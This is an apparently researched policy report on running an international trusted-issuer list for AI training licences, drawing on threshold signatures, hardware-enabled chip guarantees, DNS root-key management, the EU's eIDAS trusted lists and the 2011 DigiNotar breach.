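9. Check the licence itself: the signature, the developer's name, the data centre, the dates and the ceiling on computation.

A provider can use the edition number to detect an old copy only if it has already seen a newer one. An attacker could intercept the provider's connection and keep sending edition 41 after the list keeper has removed B in edition 42. The provider has never seen 42, so it has no reason to reject 41. This "freeze" attack works only until edition 41 expires. If each edition lasts 30 days, the attacker could keep the provider accepting B's licences for up to 30 days.

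Shorter expiry dates would require the key holders to sign more often, even though their keys should be kept offline. The Update Framework avoids this with an extra key, which a computer uses automatically at regular intervals to sign a small file identifying the latest edition. That file expires quickly. The extra key is online and therefore easier to steal, but a thief couldn't use it to add a regulator to the list. At worst, the thief could hide new editions until the old one expires.

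*Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from the software-signing project Sigstore, calls this signal a "heartbeat" and says it is by far the most controversial part of the framework, aimed at "a pretty narrow threat model". The threat looks broader for AI licences, because if providers let customers supply the paperwork, the company with the most to gain from an old edition might be the one delivering it.

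The provider can't rely on the date on a licence to check B's status at the time of signing, because B's regulator writes that date. A regulator that lost its status on 1 June, or a thief with its key, can sign a licence on 10 June and date it 28 May. The signature shows only that nobody has altered the date since. The provider needs evidence from somebody else, such as an entry that an independent register made on the day of issue.

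The rules also have to cover what happens when the list expires before a new edition arrives. The Update Framework reports the expiry and lets the application's developer decide what to do. A sensible rule for licences might let current training runs finish but allow no new ones. Without a common rule, each provider will choose for itself, and will have a financial reason not to refuse customers.

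### How many signatures are enough?

Under a threshold signature rule, written k of n, a change takes effect if at least k of n named key holders sign it. If b of them refuse, n − b remain, and the change fails when n − b is less than k. Blocking a change therefore takes at least n − k + 1 refusals.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the number of votes needed to block a change as n − k, where n is the number of holders and k is the number who must sign. This is one vote too few, and the correct number is n − k + 1. With five holders and a threshold of four, n − k is 1, but if one holder refuses, the other four can still sign, so it takes two to block a change. If all holders must sign, n − k is 0, which would give a veto to a state with no votes. The slip doesn't damage their argument, but a government that relied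 on the formula could settle for one vote in five, wrongly thinking it had a veto.

The number of signatures required also affects how easily a thief could forge the list. Suppose there are five keys, and over some period a thief has a 2 per cent chance of getting each one, independently of the others. If one signature is enough, the chance that the thief can forge a list is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. If three are required, the chance of getting exactly three keys is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98². Adding the much smaller chances of getting four or five brings the total to about 0.008 per cent, or one in 13,000.

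| Signatures needed, out of 5 | Refusals that block a change | Chance that a thief can forge a list | Chance that lost keys halt all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9.6% | 0.0000003% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.38% | 0.00008% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.008% | 0.008% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.00008% | 0.38% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.0000003% | 9.6% |

Requiring all five signatures makes forgery practically impossible, but a single lost key then blocks every change to the list, and that happens almost one time in ten. Requiring three of the five protects well against both forgery and lost keys.

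These odds assume that thefts are independent. If all five holders used the same signing device, and there were a one-in-a-thousand chance that a flaw in it gave a thief every key, the forgery risk at three of five would rise fourteenfold, to about 0.11 per cent. The risk would be closer to the table's figures if the holders were in different countries and used hardware from different manufacturers. The table also leaves out governments that withhold a signature on purpose, a political problem that no choice of k solves.

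A threshold above half also prevents two conflicting editions of the list, one with B on it and one without, from both being approved unless some holders sign both. If k of n holders must sign each edition, at least 2k − n of them would have to sign both. That is at least one holder at three of five and at least three at four of five. At two of five, two separate pairs could sign contradictory lists without any holder signing twice.

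### A scheme for chips

ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part study of how such a rule could govern AI chips, published in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip and a smaller "guarantee processor". Everything going to or from the AI chip passes through this processor, which could block any computation that breaks the current rules, for example one above a certain size without an unexpired licence. An attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the secret keys inside and could permanently disable the AI chip.

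The power to set the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. The researchers are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security.

For the international version, Aarne and Petrie suggest a small set of "approvers", probably major states or blocs. The manufacturer would install their public keys when it assembled the chip, and every approver would have to sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules would expire, perhaps after three months, and a chip without newer rules would then lock.

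Unanimity stops a majority from writing rules that slow down the type of chip a rival depends on, but it also lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can be. Adding approvers tends to make this worse and slows down agreement, so Aarne and Petrie would let smaller states share a single approver's seat. They also consider k-of-n voting, with more votes for some states and possibly some for large companies. But they expect every major state to insist on enough votes to block new rules, which would in effect bring back the veto.

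Expiry and unanimity together let any one approver threaten to shut down every chip in the system, because the chips stop if the approvers can't agree within three months. The threat would be most serious from a state that had secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips, because it could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. This only partly solves the problem, because under a majority rule with three approvers, any two could still refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Requiring only one signature would prevent that, since all three would have to refuse before the chips stopped.

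But a low threshold makes secret double signing easier. Suppose all three approvers sign stricter rules after new evidence of danger. If an extension needs only one signature, one of them could secretly extend the old rules and keep using them in some of its data centres, where the chips cannot detect that newer rules exist. If extensions need two signatures, the cheating state needs another approver's help.

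Chips could also prove to outsiders which rules they are running, but a state could hide a shipment of chips in a secret data centre and claim it had gone missing. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two documents with conflicting numbers or dates. They leave the details to further research.

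A fallback ruleset would make losing a vote less harmful to a state. When a chip's rules expired, it would drop to a permanent, restricted mode that always allowed small computations, instead of locking. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. The state could continue most ordinary uses of AI, though they doubt that any major state would accept being excluded from frontier research indefinitely. They also expect a fallback to be very hard to build into early versions. Nobody could patch a security flaw in it without the users' cooperation.

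Some of this would have to change for a trusted-issuer list. If B is one of the approvers, it can refuse to sign the edition that removes it. When the old edition is about to expire, the others can either extend it with B still on it or let the whole list lapse and reject one another's licences as well as B's. The extension rule would then protect B, although it is meant to protect everyone from an approver that withholds its signature to force concessions.

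The companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), gives short pseudocode for how a chip would count the signatures. The chip first computes the fingerprint of the proposed update and starts with an empty set of valid signers. It then goes through the signatures one at a time, skipping any from a signer who isn't on the authorised list or whom it has already counted. It checks each of the others against the signer's public key and, if the signature matches, adds the signer to the set. The chip accepts the update as soon as the set has k members, and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

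This routine doesn't check whether the update is recent or has expired, so other parts of the system have to do that. It also counts signers by name, so if the table of authorised signers listed the same key under two names, one holder could sign once and count as two. The Update Framework avoids this by deriving a key's identifier from the key itself.

Petrie and Aarne would let the threshold vary with the type of update. A change to the whole system might need a supermajority, while adjusting a number within an agreed range could need fewer signatures. A list keeper could likewise require fewer signatures to suspend a regulator than to admit one. An update could also change who may sign future updates, or how many signatures those updates need. Such an update needs a threshold at least as high as any other, because otherwise a few key holders could use the lower threshold to vote out the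 rest.

Publishing new rules doesn't force anyone to install them. Petrie and Aarne propose giving each chip a short-lived operating permit that includes the oldest version of the rules the chip may run. The chip stops if its version is too old or if it has gone too long without a new permit. Permits can arrive by any route, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. With three-month permits, an operator can ignore new rules for up to three months.

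### How the internet guards its root key

The internet's domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses, has used a root key since 2010. Signatures made with the key let a computer check that nobody has tampered with the answer to a lookup. An organisation called Public Technical Identifiers manages the key under a contract with ICANN.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the rules for the key, which staff keep inside tamper-resistant hardware. Activating the hardware takes three of seven "crypto officers", none of whom may be affiliated with the operator, ICANN or Verisign, the American company that handles the everyday signing. The officers insert their smartcards one at a time, and enough of them must stay while the hardware is active. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which the public policy prints, so the protection has to come from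 the locked boxes, the secure building and the other people in the room.

According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, the ceremonies usually take place four times a year. At a typical ceremony, participants use the root key to sign the working keys for the next three months of routine signing.

The backups have a different threshold. The operator encrypts copies of the root key and divides the key that unlocks them into seven shares, which outsiders hold. Any five shares can reconstruct that key. Every holder must prove once a year that they still have their share. By the formula above, losing three shares would prevent recovery from the shares, while five of the seven officers would have to be missing to stop a ceremony. The higher threshold makes sense for the backups because somebody with the encrypted copies and enough shares could recover the root key outside the operator's control.

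This is a weaker kind of threshold than the one Aarne and Petrie want. The officers unlock one key, so a computer checking a domain name receives one ordinary signature, which doesn't show whether three officers were present. That works because the officers are there to prevent theft and quiet misuse, not to vote on policy. Rival governments would have good reason to want separate keys, because a cloud provider could then count the signatures itself and no single operator could change the list.

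Ceremonies also have to happen on time. The policy limits each root-key signature to 21 days of validity and, in normal circumstances, to an expiry date no more than 180 days ahead. In April 2020, during the pandemic, the operator added an exception that lets it sign further ahead, and lock the signatures away until they are due, if it has reason to doubt that it can hold the next ceremonies. This would be riskier for a trusted-issuer list, because an edition signed a year early would include every regulator that the key holders trusted when they signed it.

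### Replacing a root key

A provider can't look up a new root key on the list, because it needs the root key to trust the list. In The Update Framework, holders of both the old and new keys must sign the file that changes the root keys. If the current rule requires two signatures and the new one will require three, the file needs at least two signatures from the old set of keys and three from the new set. A computer that has been switched off for several years downloads every intermediate file in order and checks each against the one before, so it never has to accept keys it can't verify. If thieves have stolen fewer keys than the threshold, the remaining holders can replace those keys in the same way.

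ICANN planned to replace the domain name system's root key for the first time on 11 October 2017, but postponed the change after seeing confusing signals in the root server system, as its *The Recent KSK Rollover Summary and Next Steps* (2018) recounts. It made the change exactly a year later, and the operators of resolvers, the servers that look up domain names for users, turned out to be well prepared.

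ICANN then planned to change the key every three years, but the next change took eight. In July 2026 ICANN blamed the pandemic and a switch to new hardware, which had required a fresh key. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* shows how the switch delayed the change: ICANN abandoned a key from April 2023, generated its replacement in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. Resolvers that update automatically will accept a new root key once they have seen it signed by the current key for 30 days. By July 2026 more than 95 per cent of the resolvers that report their status had accepted the new key.

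The new key took over on 11 October 2026. Four days later, JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's .jp domain, relayed ICANN's statement that the change had gone as planned. ICANN was still looking into reports that the change had affected some systems. The old key remains a valid trust anchor until its operator revokes it, which IANA has scheduled for 11 January 2027. Until then, a thief with a copy could still do damage. The operator will remove the old key from the root zone on 22 March and delete its private half at a ceremony in late April. It plans to generate the next root key the following day.

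The 30-day wait also protects against theft. A thief with the current root key could sign a replacement that only the thief controlled. Resolvers that accepted new keys at once would then trust the replacement even after ICANN had revoked the stolen key. The delay gives people time to notice the unannounced key before resolvers accept it.

The latest key took two and a half years to go from creation to use, which is far too slow in an emergency. ICANN now intends to publish each successor about two years before it is due, so that resolvers already trust it if a change has to come early. A list keeper for AI licences could do the same by giving providers the public halves of a spare set of keys and storing the private halves elsewhere. Chip makers could install the spare public keys at the factory.

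Root keys must also stay secure as codebreaking improves. Under the policy, the root key must be a 2048-bit RSA key and is expected to be used for about five years. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break this type of key. ICANN consulted on a new signature algorithm in early 2026 and received 12 submissions, according to its *Summary Report Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026). Responses ranged from broad support to technical concerns, including about a plan to shorten one of the working keys. For AI chips, Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures that resist quantum computers, partly because AI may speed up progress in quantum computing.

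None of these methods works once thieves have enough root keys to meet the threshold, because the thieves can then sign a replacement too. The Update Framework's specification describes safe recovery in that case as "nearly impossible". It recommends sending out new keys through a separate channel and assuming that the thieves have already taken over the affected machines. A cloud provider's staff could at least telephone the ministries involved and install new keys by hand. A sealed chip would accept the thieves' rules as genuine, and its owner might have to replace the hardware.

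## How does the European Union keep its lists of trusted issuers?

The European Union has run a layered system of trusted-issuer lists for electronic signatures and related services since July 2016, under its eIDAS regulation. If a company in Portugal receives a contract signed electronically in Malta, its software can look up whether the signature counts. Companies called trust service providers issue the certificates that tie a person or firm to a signing key. They also sell time stamps, website certificates and long-term archiving.

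A provider that meets the regulation's stricter requirements is called "qualified". Under the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, as amended in 2024, a qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Member states must recognise a qualified signature based on a qualified certificate issued in any other member state.

In the Union, private companies do most of the signing and a national supervisor vouches for them, whereas Country B's AI regulator would sign licences itself. But the supervisors are in much the same position as B's regulator would be, because each is a national authority whose decisions every other country has to accept, and foreigners see little of its work.

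### How a provider gets onto a list

A company that wants to become qualified first pays for an audit by a conformity assessment body, an independent firm that a national accreditation body has approved. ILNAS's *Digital Trust Process*, which describes the arrangements in Luxembourg, says these firms should be accredited to one international standard and one European standard.

The company sends the audit report to the national supervisory body, which must check for itself that the company complies. The supervisor asks the country's cybersecurity authority to check the company's security and report back within two months. The supervisor should decide within three months of the application or explain the delay. If it finds that the company complies, it grants qualified status and informs the body that keeps the national trusted list. In Luxembourg, the supervisor, ILNAS, also keeps the list.

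The company may start selling the service as qualified only after the list shows its new status, even if the supervisor has already approved it. This is because market operators use the lists to validate a provider's status, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2164* (2025), which updated the format of the lists. A relying party that finds no entry doesn't have to check with the Maltese authorities whether one is pending.

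After that the provider must pay for a new audit at least every 24 months and send the supervisor the report within three working days. It must also report serious security breaches within 24 hours. If a customer suffers damage because a qualified provider broke the rules, the law presumes the provider was at fault unless the provider can prove otherwise. Each country's maximum fine for a company must be at least €5 million or 1 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

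An assessor paid by the client it audits has some reason to keep that client happy. The supervisor can correct for this by observing audits or ordering extra ones at any time, but only if it has enough staff and is willing to do so. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2021), which evaluated the regulation's first years, found that the rules lacked detail on the assessors' obligations, liability and competence. The 2024 amendment required the Commission to set common standards for accreditation and audits by May 2025.

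### The list of lists

Each member state signs and publishes its own list, and tells the European Commission who keeps the list, where to find it, and which certificates verify its signature. The Commission compiles this information into one signed file, the List of Trusted Lists. According to *Lista de Listas de Confiança (EU LOTL)*, a page of the Portuguese government's signature validator, edition 394 came out on 10 September 2026, and the next was due by 10 March 2027.

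To check the Maltese contract, the Portuguese company's software first verifies the Commission's signature on the list of lists, which gives the address of Malta's list and the certificates for checking it. The software downloads Malta's list, verifies its signature, and looks for the public key of the provider that issued the signer's certificate. If the key is there, the software reads the provider's status on the relevant date. It also checks that the signer's certificate is marked as qualified, that the certificate was valid when the person signed, and that nobody has altered the contract since.

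The Commission doesn't sign the entries for Maltese providers, so it can't add a company to Malta's list or remove one. But a thief with one of the Commission's keys could publish a false list of lists that pointed to a forged Maltese list and supplied the key to verify it. Anyone who trusted the false list of lists would then accept any providers the thief had invented.

The European Commission's *LOTL Pivot Mechanism Explanation* tells relying parties to accept an edition of the list signed with any one of the authorised certificates, a threshold of one. In its worked example, three certificates are in force at a time. At the 2 per cent risk per key assumed earlier, a thief would have about a 5.9 per cent chance of getting at least one of the three keys, though the Commission may well guard its keys much better than that figure assumes.

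Trust in the system starts with a notice that the Commission publishes in the Official Journal, the Union's gazette of laws. The notice gives the address of the list of lists and the certificates that may sign it. To change the certificates, the Commission publishes a special edition of the list, called a pivot, which contains the new set and can be verified with the old one. Software that has been offline catches up through the pivots one by one, as in The Update Framework. For 15 days after a pivot, the Commission signs with neither the newly announced certificates nor the removed ones, to give relying parties time to adjust.

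The Commission can also replace the whole set of certificates by publishing a new notice in the Official Journal, for instance after a security incident. This lets it recover even if a thief has a signing key, because the thief can sign a false pivot but can't publish a notice in the Journal. The people who run the checking software can then install the new certificates by hand.

That manual step can go wrong. Open eID's *LOTL update April 2026* warned users of SiVa, a program for validating signatures, to update their trusted certificates and the address of the Journal notice before 29 April. Many of those who didn't would be unable to load the European list of lists or any member state's list, and so unable to verify any issuer in the Union. An administrator in a hurry may then be tempted to switch the check off.

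The gap between editions is also long, so a freeze attack using the 10 September edition could hide a change to Malta's signing certificates for up to six months. It could not hide the removal of a single Maltese provider, because that would appear in Malta's own list.

### Withdrawing the status

Article 20 of the regulation covers qualified providers that break the rules. If an audit finds, for example, that a provider has been issuing certificates without properly checking who its customers are, the supervisor requires it to fix the problem, by a deadline if appropriate. If the provider doesn't, the supervisor considers the extent, duration and consequences of the failure, and can withdraw the qualified status of the whole company or only of the affected service. It then informs the provider and the list keeper, which updates the entry.

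Under the original text, *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), the supervisor "may withdraw" the status at this point. Since the 2024 amendment, the supervisor "shall" withdraw it where the failure justifies doing so. This makes it harder for a supervisor to ignore a serious failure, though the supervisor still decides what counts as justified. The amendment also requires the supervisor to withdraw the status, where justified, if the cybersecurity or data protection authority reports that a provider has broken the rules in that authority's field. In that case, the regulation doesn't require the supervisor to give the provider time to fix the problem first.

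The Malta Communications Authority (MCA) supervises providers, runs the national list and publishes withdrawals. MCA's *Withdrawn Trust Services* records that ANF AC Malta lost its status on 11 October 2017 for three kinds of certificate, covering electronic signatures, electronic seals (the equivalent for organisations) and websites. On 2 February 2026, eWitness Malta lost its status for two services that preserve old signatures and seals. No other qualified provider took over any of these services.

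The Maltese table gives no reasons for the withdrawals. They may not have been punishments, since a provider can choose to leave the market after giving its supervisor three months' notice. They confirm that a supervisor can end one service at a time, but they don't show how readily supervisors act against a company that wants to stay. The best-known European removal, of the Dutch company DigiNotar in 2011, happened under an older directive.

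### Why old entries stay on the list

When a provider loses its status, the keeper of a European trusted list leaves the entry in place, changes its current status and keeps the earlier ones with their dates. T1T's *Trusted List (TL)* explains that a trust store, the simpler kind of list found in ordinary software, usually loses the entry altogether when somebody compromises the key.

The lists keep a provider's history because a contract can outlast the company behind its signatures. A mortgage may run for thirty years, and the provider may close after three. If the list keeper deleted the provider, software checking the mortgage later couldn't tell whether the provider had ever been qualified. With the history, the software can check the provider's status on the date the mortgage was signed. Article 32 makes that date important, because a signature is valid only if, among other things,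 the certificate was qualified and valid at the time of signing. The European Commission's instructions for reading the lists say that an entry shows whether a certificate "is or was" qualified on a given date.

Take ANF AC Malta, and suppose that it had been qualified throughout the summer of 2017.

| Certificate issued | Contract signed | Qualified signature? |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | September 2017 | Yes, with proof of the date |
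| August 2017 | November 2017 | No, because the provider was no longer qualified |
| November 2017 | November 2017 | No, for the same reason |

In the middle row, the September contract stays valid, but the customer can no longer use the August certificate to make new qualified signatures. This differs from the kind of cut-off date defined for certificates, under which anything issued earlier stays valid.

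Customers can backdate contracts just as a regulator can backdate licences, so the September contract remains valid only if somebody can prove when the customer signed it. Under the regulation, they can do this with a qualified time stamp, which is a provider's signed statement that a document existed in its current form at a certain moment. The law presumes that the stamp's date is accurate. It is safer to get the stamp from a provider other than the one whose certificate is in question, since a company that has lost control of its signing keys may also have lost control of its clock.

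A weakness of the status history is that it records when the supervisor acted, not when the provider went wrong. If a provider stopped checking identities in January and the supervisor withdrew its status in June, the list will show "granted" for the months between, and certificates the provider issued to impostors in March will pass the check. The provider can revoke those certificates one by one, but each revocation takes effect only when published, so a signature an impostor made in April will still look valid. Software that reads only the list can't take account of other evidence, as a court could when considering an April contract.

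ETSI, the European standards body that defines the status codes, applies "withdrawn" both to services that have lost qualified status and to services that never obtained it. Readers therefore have to check a service's history before concluding that a supervisor took away its qualified status.

### When the supervisor is the problem

Now suppose the supervisor in member state B fails to do its job. It lists a provider that sells certificates to anyone who pays, and B's government is content with this because the provider brings in business. The file is in order, the Commission's list points to B's list, and B's list gives the provider's status as "granted".

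Other countries must recognise B's qualified certificates, and the regulation forbids them to add mandatory requirements to the common ones. They can't require anything more secure than a qualified signature for cross-border use of their online public services. A private company could decline to do business with customers of B's providers, but a court would still have to treat those customers' signatures as handwritten ones. A provider from B can therefore sell throughout the Union, which gives careless companies a reason to establish themselves wherever supervision is weakest.

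Peer review would be the obvious remedy, but no article of the regulation requires member states to review one another's supervision of trust service providers. Under the regulation, they do review one another's electronic identity schemes, the government-backed logins that citizens use for public services. Even there, the European Commission's evaluation found that peer review hadn't always produced a common understanding of how much assurance a scheme gave.

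A supervisor can ask its counterpart in another member state to inspect a provider there or take action against it, and the two may investigate jointly. The counterpart can refuse if it considers the request disproportionate, outside its powers or contrary to the regulation. The requesting supervisor can then raise the matter in the European Digital Identity Cooperation Group, where member states' representatives meet under the Commission's chairmanship. The group can discuss the refusal, but the regulation gives it no power to overrule it. Supervisors also meet through FESA, an older, informal group. Santin (2019) counted 22 supervisory bodies from the Union among its members and reported that they met at least twice a year. Embarrassment in front of colleagues probably helps correct a careless supervisor, but it is unlikely to sway one whose government wants the provider on the list.

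Each supervisor must also send the Commission a yearly report on its main activities, but a supervisor that deliberately lists bad providers will presumably leave that out.

The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a member state that breaks Union law, starting with a letter of formal notice. In an unrelated case in the European Commission's *November infringements package* (2025), Poland had two months to reply to such a letter, after which the Commission could issue a reasoned opinion, a formal demand to comply. If a state still doesn't comply, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, and a state that ignores the judgment can be fined. Another member state can also bring a case. It is unclear whether anyone has ever brought a case over a trusted list.

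Proceedings of this kind often take years, and the Commission would have to prove that B broke the law. It would have a good case if B had no working supervisor, since the regulation requires each state to give its supervisor the necessary powers and adequate resources. A breach would be much harder to prove if the supervisor had studied the audit reports and reached a lenient conclusion. When the Commission evaluated the system in 2021, it found that supervisors and assessors interpreted the requirements differently and that no one could conclude that a level playing field had been "fully achieved". These differences don't prove that anyone listed an unfit provider, but B could use them to defend its supervisor's decision. The common standards that the 2024 amendment calls for should weaken this defence.

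The Commission has the signing keys, so it could leave B's list out of the next edition in an afternoon. Software across the Union would soon stop finding any of B's providers, including those that follow the rules. But the regulation's articles on trusted lists and supervision don't give the Commission that power. Article 22 says it "shall make available" the information that member states send it, and the Commission's own account of the list of lists describes routine new editions as publishing the changes that states have notified. B could sue the Commission over the omission and, on the wording of Article 22, would probably win.

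The rules for identity schemes also defer to member states. After a security breach, the state that runs the scheme must suspend it. If the state hasn't fixed the problem within three months, it must announce that it is withdrawing the scheme, and the Commission then amends the published list. If the state doesn't make that announcement, the Commission has no separate power under these rules to withdraw the scheme.

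Companies outside the system can sometimes act faster. Browser makers can report concerns about website certificates to the national supervisor, which must investigate. This arrangement followed a long dispute over whether browsers should have to accept EU-listed issuers.

### Providers from outside the Union

A provider in Japan, for example, can't join a national list by applying to a European supervisor, because supervisors are responsible for providers established in their own territory. Under Article 14, its services can gain the same legal standing if the Union concludes an international agreement with Japan, or if the Commission adopts an implementing act, a binding decision that it makes with a committee of member states' representatives. An agreement requires Japan to recognise the Union's qualified services in return, but the regulation sets no such condition for an implementing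 act.

In both cases the outside providers must meet the requirements that apply to European ones, and their country must keep and publish a trusted list. A country can build the whole technical system and still have no legal recognition, since the European Commission's *TLSO Community* page offers software for managing trusted lists that don't appear in the list of lists. The United Kingdom kept its own amended copy of the regulation when it left the Union, but similar rules alone don't satisfy Article 14.

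This makes foreign countries easier to remove than members. If Japan's supervisor became unreliable, the Commission and the committee could presumably repeal the implementing act that admitted Japan. They have no comparable decision to repeal for B, because its place in the system comes with its membership of the Union.

### What would carry over to AI licences

Most of this system would work for AI licences with little change. States could publish signed, machine-readable entries in a common format, and a cloud provider's software could check an issuer's status on the day it signed a licence. Independent time stamps would stop a removed regulator from backdating new licences. An official gazette, or several national ones, could carry the root keys. The rule that an issuer must be on the list before it starts work would also be easy to copy.

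A member state may, by agreement, designate another member state's supervisor instead of setting up its own. A similar arrangement could be useful for AI licensing. Few countries could assess frontier AI developers today, and a small country might do better to rely on another country's competent regulator than to set up a weak one.

The division of labour between the Commission and the member states would work poorly for AI licensing. The Commission's list of lists can be a clerical document because member states make the real decisions in their national lists, each of which may contain several companies. In AI licensing, most countries would have a single issuer, their own regulator. A national list with that one entry would show a foreign cloud provider only that the government approved of the regulator it had appointed. The important decision would be whether to include the country in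 the central list, and the Commission has no power to make it.

Status history would also need a rule for licences that are still running when their issuer is removed. For a contract signed in September, the list only has to establish whether the signature was valid. But if a regulator issues a training licence in September and the list keeper removes the regulator in November, the licence may have ten months left to run. The history would confirm that the regulator was in good standing when it signed, but somebody would still have to decide whether the training could continue.

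The duty to recognise other countries' issuers depends most on the Union itself. Portugal accepts certificates from Maltese providers it has never inspected, partly because both countries are bound by the same courts and neither would lightly give up the single market over a dispute about signatures. If a provider cheats, the customer can usually sue for damages. The United States and China have no common court that could order either to improve its AI regulator, and damages won't retrieve a dangerous model once copies have spread. If a treaty copied the European duty of recognition without the courts, a cloud provider in country A would have to honour country B's licences however B's regulator behaved. To avoid that, the states would have to let the list keeper remove B's regulator from the list, or let A refuse B's licences.

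## What did the removal of DigiNotar show?

Browser makers decide for themselves whose certificates to accept. In 2011 they removed DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, within days of learning that an intruder had used its systems to produce false certificates. Certificate authorities sign digital certificates stating who controls a website. When people visit their bank's website, the browser checks that an authority on its list has signed the site's certificate. According to *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, browsers trusted about 600 authorities at the time and would accept a certificate for any website from any of them. Anyone who could make DigiNotar's equipment sign a certificate could therefore impersonate any website, including Google's.

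DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries, and by 2011 it belonged to an American company, VASCO Data Security. It sold website certificates under its own brand and qualified certificates for electronic signatures. It also issued certificates under a government scheme called PKIoverheid, which public bodies used to protect their websites and the traffic between their computers. It signed these with a key that the Dutch state had certified with its own root key. Browsers accepted these certificates because they trusted the state's root key, whether or not they trusted DigiNotar itself.

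### The break-in

Fox-IT, a Dutch security firm, investigated the break-in, first for DigiNotar and then also for the interior ministry. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the firm's final report, traces the intruder's route. On 17 June 2011 the intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers, and from there into the office network. By 1 July the intruder had reached the part of the network with the eight servers that issued certificates. The intruder first tried to create a false certificate on 2 July and first succeeded on 10 July.

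The intruder could issue false certificates without stealing a private key. DigiNotar kept its keys in a protected hardware device, in a room behind interlocking doors and a hand scanner. Staff activated each key with a smartcard, but they left some keys active all the time so the servers could sign routine lists of revoked certificates. Anyone who controlled those servers could make the device sign a false certificate. Officers are present at the internet's root-key ceremonies to prevent this kind of misuse.

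DigiNotar protected its network much less carefully than its premises. In Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, Prins (2011) found that one username and a weak password gave access to all the issuing servers. The public web servers ran outdated software. The servers that Fox-IT examined had no antivirus protection, and the most critical ones contained malicious programs that antivirus software can normally detect. DigiNotar also stored the issuing servers' logs on the servers themselves, where the intruder could tamper with them.

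Fox-IT counted 531 false certificates, in names including Google, Facebook, Skype, the CIA and MI6. Hoogstraaten and colleagues warned that the list was incomplete.

### Forty-one days of silence

DigiNotar's automatic daily test, which compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, had stopped working. When the test resumed on 19 July, it found a mismatch. (*Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011), a letter from the Dutch government to parliament, gives the date as 19 June, but Fox-IT's final report gives July.) DigiNotar revoked 128 false certificates that day, 129 more on 21 July and another 75 on 27 July. On 28 July it learned that somebody in Iran had been checking whether one of them was valid. By the end of the month, its staff nevertheless believed they had contained the problem.

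DigiNotar told neither the browser makers nor the government about the breach. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a review by the Dutch state's audit service, noted that issuers of state certificates had a contractual duty to report serious incidents to Logius, the government's digital services agency.

The July revocations missed a certificate that covered Google's web addresses, including Gmail. Prins found no trace of its serial number in DigiNotar's records, so the company didn't know to revoke it. Browsers could check with DigiNotar's server whether a certificate had been revoked, but the server returned "good" for any serial number it had no record of. From 4 August somebody used the certificate on a large scale to intercept traffic between Iranian users and Google. When the users' browsers checked the certificate, the server returned "good" and logged their IP addresses.

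In that log, Fox-IT counted 298,140 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. The count is only a rough guide to the number of people affected, because several people can share an address and one person can use several.

On 1 September, DigiNotar followed Fox-IT's advice and changed the server to return "revoked" for any certificate missing from its records. An AI licensing scheme could work that way from the start. Each regulator would keep a register of its licences, and cloud providers would refuse any licence that isn't on it. The register would need to include each licence's fingerprint, because Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the intruder might have been able to give false certificates the serial numbers of genuine ones.

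The attack came to light because Google's Chrome browser ran an extra check on certificates for Google sites. In late August a Gmail user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a Google forum. The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, Govcert, on 29 August, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate that evening, 41 days after discovering the break-in.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, removed DigiNotar that week. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gave three reasons: DigiNotar had failed to report the break-in, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. Blocking the false certificates one by one would have required a complete list. If DigiNotar had told browser makers on 19 July, they would have had 16 days before the mass interception began, probably enough to prevent most of it.

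Mozilla contrasted DigiNotar with Comodo, another certificate authority, which had reported a similar attack immediately in March 2011 and was not removed. Treating prompt reporting more leniently encourages honesty, since an issuer that expects removal for any mistake has a strong reason to hide one. But Comodo had about a quarter of the world market, and ENISA observed that authorities of that size are arguably too large to fail. It is unclear from these two cases alone whether Comodo survived because it was honest or because it was big.

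### The exemption for the state

Mozilla's first update exempted DigiNotar's state certificates. According to *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, a study by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie), DigiNotar told Govcert on the morning of 30 August that the intruder had compromised only its own-brand certificates. Govcert then told Mozilla that DigiNotar issued the state certificates through a separate process and that, in Govcert's assessment, they were sound. The government asked for an exemption, and Mozilla agreed. The Register (2011) reported that Google and possibly Microsoft made the same exception.

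Fox-IT began its investigation only that day, so Govcert probably based its assessment largely on what DigiNotar had told it. Govcert was in effect repeating, in the government's name, the assurances of a company that had hidden a break-in for six weeks.

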